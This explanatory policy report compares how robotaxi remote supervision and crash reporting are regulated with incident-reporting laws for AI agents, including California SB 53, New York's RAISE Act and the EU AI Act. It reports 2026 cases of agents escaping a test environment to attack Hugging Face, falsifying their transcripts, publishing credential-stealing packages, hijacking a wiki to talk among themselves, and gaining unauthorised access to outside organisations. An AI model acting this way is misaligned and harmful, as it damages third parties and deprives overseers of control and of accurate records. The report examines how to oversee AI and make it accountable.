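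California considered a performance standard in its 2024 draft rules, which set time limits for retrieving stranded vehicles and percentage targets for meeting them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that companies might not be able to meet the limits consistently and asked how the DMV would measure compliance. The adopted deployment rules set no retrieval deadline.

The lack of targets extends beyond remote staffing. SFCTA (2025) complained that the California DMV can act against an "unreasonable risk" without defining one in numbers, and asked for enforceable thresholds. The DMV said of safety cases that no single standard covers all of automated driving, so each company should explain its methods. That is a fair reason not to set one pass mark for an entire automated driving system, but the state could still limit how long a stopped car may wait for help.

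The better staffing rule depends on the job. A remote driver should control only one vehicle at a time. A ratio of vehicles to staff makes sense for continuous monitors because their attention is limited even when nothing happens. For remote assistants, a maximum wait during a surge in requests is more closely tied to the danger, provided that regulators also check accuracy. Regulators could test compliance with the limit through unannounced drills in which a set share of the fleet sends simulated requests at once, and reduce the fleet size of any company that fails until it passes.

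## What carries over to other autonomous AI systems

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks such as writing code, browsing the web or sending messages with little supervision. A developer may run hundreds of agents at once and have a few people answer their questions, much as Waymo does with its cars. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and regulators had to work out which of these incidents the companies had a duty to report.

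California's expert report on frontier AI (the most capable models) suggested a public registry of AI incidents, similar to the registries in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The laws adopted since then broadly resemble NHTSA's crash-reporting order but cover far fewer events.

### Incident-reporting laws for AI developers

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act was signed in its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version is closer to California's law and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules (*New York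 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. The consultancy KPMG warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of these state laws.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. For property damage alone, SB 53's threshold is a million times the $1,000 threshold in NHTSA's order.

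The EU's AI Act has two separate incident-reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or migration. The EU has postponed its rules for these systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so Article 73 should have little practical effect before then. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office will also receive reports about systems that a company builds on its own model (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)), which could include agents.

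| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Maximum penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | Certain crashes, including some with minor damage | Five days, or the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Individual reports, with some text withheld | About $139 million for related violations, and possible prosecution |
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | Annual anonymous totals | $1 million per violation, for statements about catastrophic risk |
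| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Without undue delay | AI Office | No duty to publish | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Article 73, largely postponed | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major infrastructure disruption, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 to 10 days in the worst cases | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, for misleading answers to an authority |

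A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the model was in internal use. The developer may amend the report but doesn't have to, whereas NHTSA's order requires updates. Cruise's first report on its October 2023 crash, which described the collision but left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian, might have qualified as a short and plain description.

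SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a misleading account of a smaller incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

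California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, though state officials may share them with the legislature and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)). AI developers have a better argument for secrecy than robotaxi companies do, because a description of how an agent broke into a network could help somebody repeat the attack. That risk justifies delaying or editing an account, but it doesn't require withholding everything except an annual total.

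### Reports and investigations in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. California's view was that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

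OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, although it may not have had to. The only part of the EU's definition of a serious incident that plausibly fits is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

The AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the model primarily responsible for the incident was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released by OpenAI on 9 July, during the incident. That release gave the EU a firmer basis for requiring a report.

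Cruise relied on a similar gap in 2023, when it decided that California's collision-reporting rule did not cover cars on deployment permits. The possible EU gap is the reverse, since it would exempt a model still in testing. A product's legal status makes no difference to the people it harms, so a reporting duty works better if it covers everything a company operates. The Institute for Law & AI recommends this change for California.

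OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public code registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had not formally reported this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Researchers also discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over an inactive German-language wiki for two months in the spring. The agents exchanged messages through the site and wrote about 18,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September. It also filed a report with the EU, but the Commission would not say when it had received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the law requires a report without undue delay, and a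 report filed only after the researchers had found the wiki would have given the regulator little information beyond what was already in the press.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August, including the power to evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests, after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according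 to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), and does not appear to have fined either.

California has announced no penalty under SB 53's reporting rules either, and outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has filed a report. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend broader incident reporting. Their recommendations were due on 16 November but were not public the next day, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

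The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require reports of specific events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is harmed. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Experience with cars supports both ideas. A company can easily tell whether an airbag deployed, but it can argue for months about whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. Ford learned of two fatal crashes involving its driver assistance system weeks after they happened, because NHTSA's order did not require it to look for them.

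### Stopping an agent and reconstructing what it did

A robotaxi in trouble can usually stop. Stopping can be dangerous, as it was when Waymo's cars stopped at San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights were out, but a stationary car does limited further harm. Many AI agents are easier to stop than a car. An agent drafting a report, for example, can wait all night for an answer without blocking traffic. Other agents cannot stop as safely. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave both databases incomplete, and stopping the agents at RubyGems would not by itself have removed the packages they had already published.

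A car's surroundings also limit the damage it can do. Software boundaries can fail on the road too, and Waymo's cars have driven into closed freeway lanes, but a car that crosses a boundary can still hit only what is nearby. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Once they got past that boundary, they could reach computers belonging to organisations that had no part in the test.

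Cruise's crash left witnesses and physical evidence, so the city would have known about it even if the company had never shown anyone its video. An AI agent's mistake may leave no trace outside the developer's logs. If an agent deletes the wrong research data on an internal server, for example, the developer may be the only one who can find out. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified their transcripts, so the developer's records can be wrong as well as private. Other incidents are easier for outsiders to detect. The German wiki was public, and an organisation whose systems an agent breaks into has its own logs. California requires robotaxi companies to keep sensor data from a crash for three years, and the Institute for Law & AI proposes that AI developers preserve evidence of an incident for five.

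### A fleet of 2,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents and has 20 people on duty to answer their questions, so each person covers 100 agents. The software decides when an agent should ask before acting. The table describes three fleets with this staffing. In each fleet, people stop 95% of the dangerous actions they are asked about. All the figures are invented.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
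|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per person on duty | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Requests from each agent | One an hour | One every ten hours | One every ten hours |
| Handling time | 30 seconds | 6 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Time each person is busy | 50 minutes an hour | 60 minutes an hour | 5 minutes an hour |
| Dangerous actions that prompt a request | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Dangerous actions that go ahead, out of 100 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 52.5 |

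Each person overseeing Fleet A gets 100 requests an hour and can just about keep up. Fleet B's agents send requests a tenth as often, but each takes twelve times as long to answer, perhaps because someone has to read a long piece of code. Fleet B's staff have no time to spare and would probably make more mistakes than assumed in the table.

Fleet C looks the best staffed, because its people are idle for 55 minutes an hour. It is by far the most dangerous of the three. The last row comes from this formula:

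Share of dangerous actions that go ahead = 1 − (share that prompt a request × share of those that people stop)

In Fleet C, the software flags 50% of dangerous actions for human review and staff stop 95% of those, so 1 − (0.5 × 0.95), or 52.5%, still go ahead. Doubling the staff would not change this result, because they cannot stop actions the software doesn't flag. Even if they judged every flagged action correctly, 50% of dangerous actions would still go ahead. If the software flagged 90% of dangerous actions, the same staff would reduce the share that go ahead to 14.5%.

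A company can get the request rate and handling time from its records. The share of failures that prompt a request is much harder to measure, because the company also has to know about failures that nobody reported. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record robotaxis passing illegally, whether or not the car asked for help. Most AI agents work without a comparable outside check, so a developer that reports few problems may have good software or may have missed problems.

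The number of supervisors matters more when many agents request help at once. If all 2,000 agents met the same confusing web page, each supervisor would have 100 requests to answer, and at 30 seconds each the last agent would wait about 50 minutes. The wait would be an inconvenience for agents that can safely pause, but it could be as serious as the backlog during San Francisco's power cut for agents in the middle of something they cannot safely leave.

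### The case against the comparison

Speed is one reason to doubt that lessons from robotaxis apply to AI agents. A car that makes a mistake at 15 mph covers about seven metres in a second, so it can hit only what is nearby. An agent can take many actions before a person reads a description of the first. A remote assistant can still help an agent that stops and asks, but a person may notice an unrequested action far too late.

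Like AI agents, Waymo's cars share software, so one defect can affect thousands of them, as the school bus recall showed. But Waymo has to buy and park each new car, while a developer with enough computing power can start another thousand agents in minutes. Agents can also work together on the same target, as they did against Hugging Face, whereas faulty robotaxis would mostly fail separately.

Crash statistics are also hard to adapt to other AI systems. Researchers can compare Waymo's injuries per million miles with those of human drivers because a mile means roughly the same thing for both, but AI agents have no such unit. Correcting a spelling mistake and changing a bank's payment software might each count as one task, though their risks are very different. Regulators can learn from thousands of small vehicle collisions, but the disasters that SB 53 covers should be so rare that a record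 without any would prove very little. This strengthens the case for reporting near misses rather than copying robotaxi crash rates, because near misses may be the only warnings available.

Vehicle regulators also have legal powers that many AI regulators lack. California can suspend a robotaxi company's permit, and NHTSA can order a recall. SB 53 creates no permit for the state to suspend and does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a second report. The EU's powers are closer to a vehicle regulator's, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents the AI Office is asking about.

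Defenders of SB 53 see its modest demands as a sensible start. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that AI changes so fast that early rules could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. A law that generates evidence helps with both problems. NHTSA made a similar choice in 2021 when it began collecting crash reports without first setting a safety standard for automated driving. Its order produced useful evidence because it covered minor crashes. SB 53, by contrast, did not require a report when 700 agents attacked another company, so it is unlikely to generate much evidence until California lowers its reporting threshold. *Trust but Verify* itself says that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.
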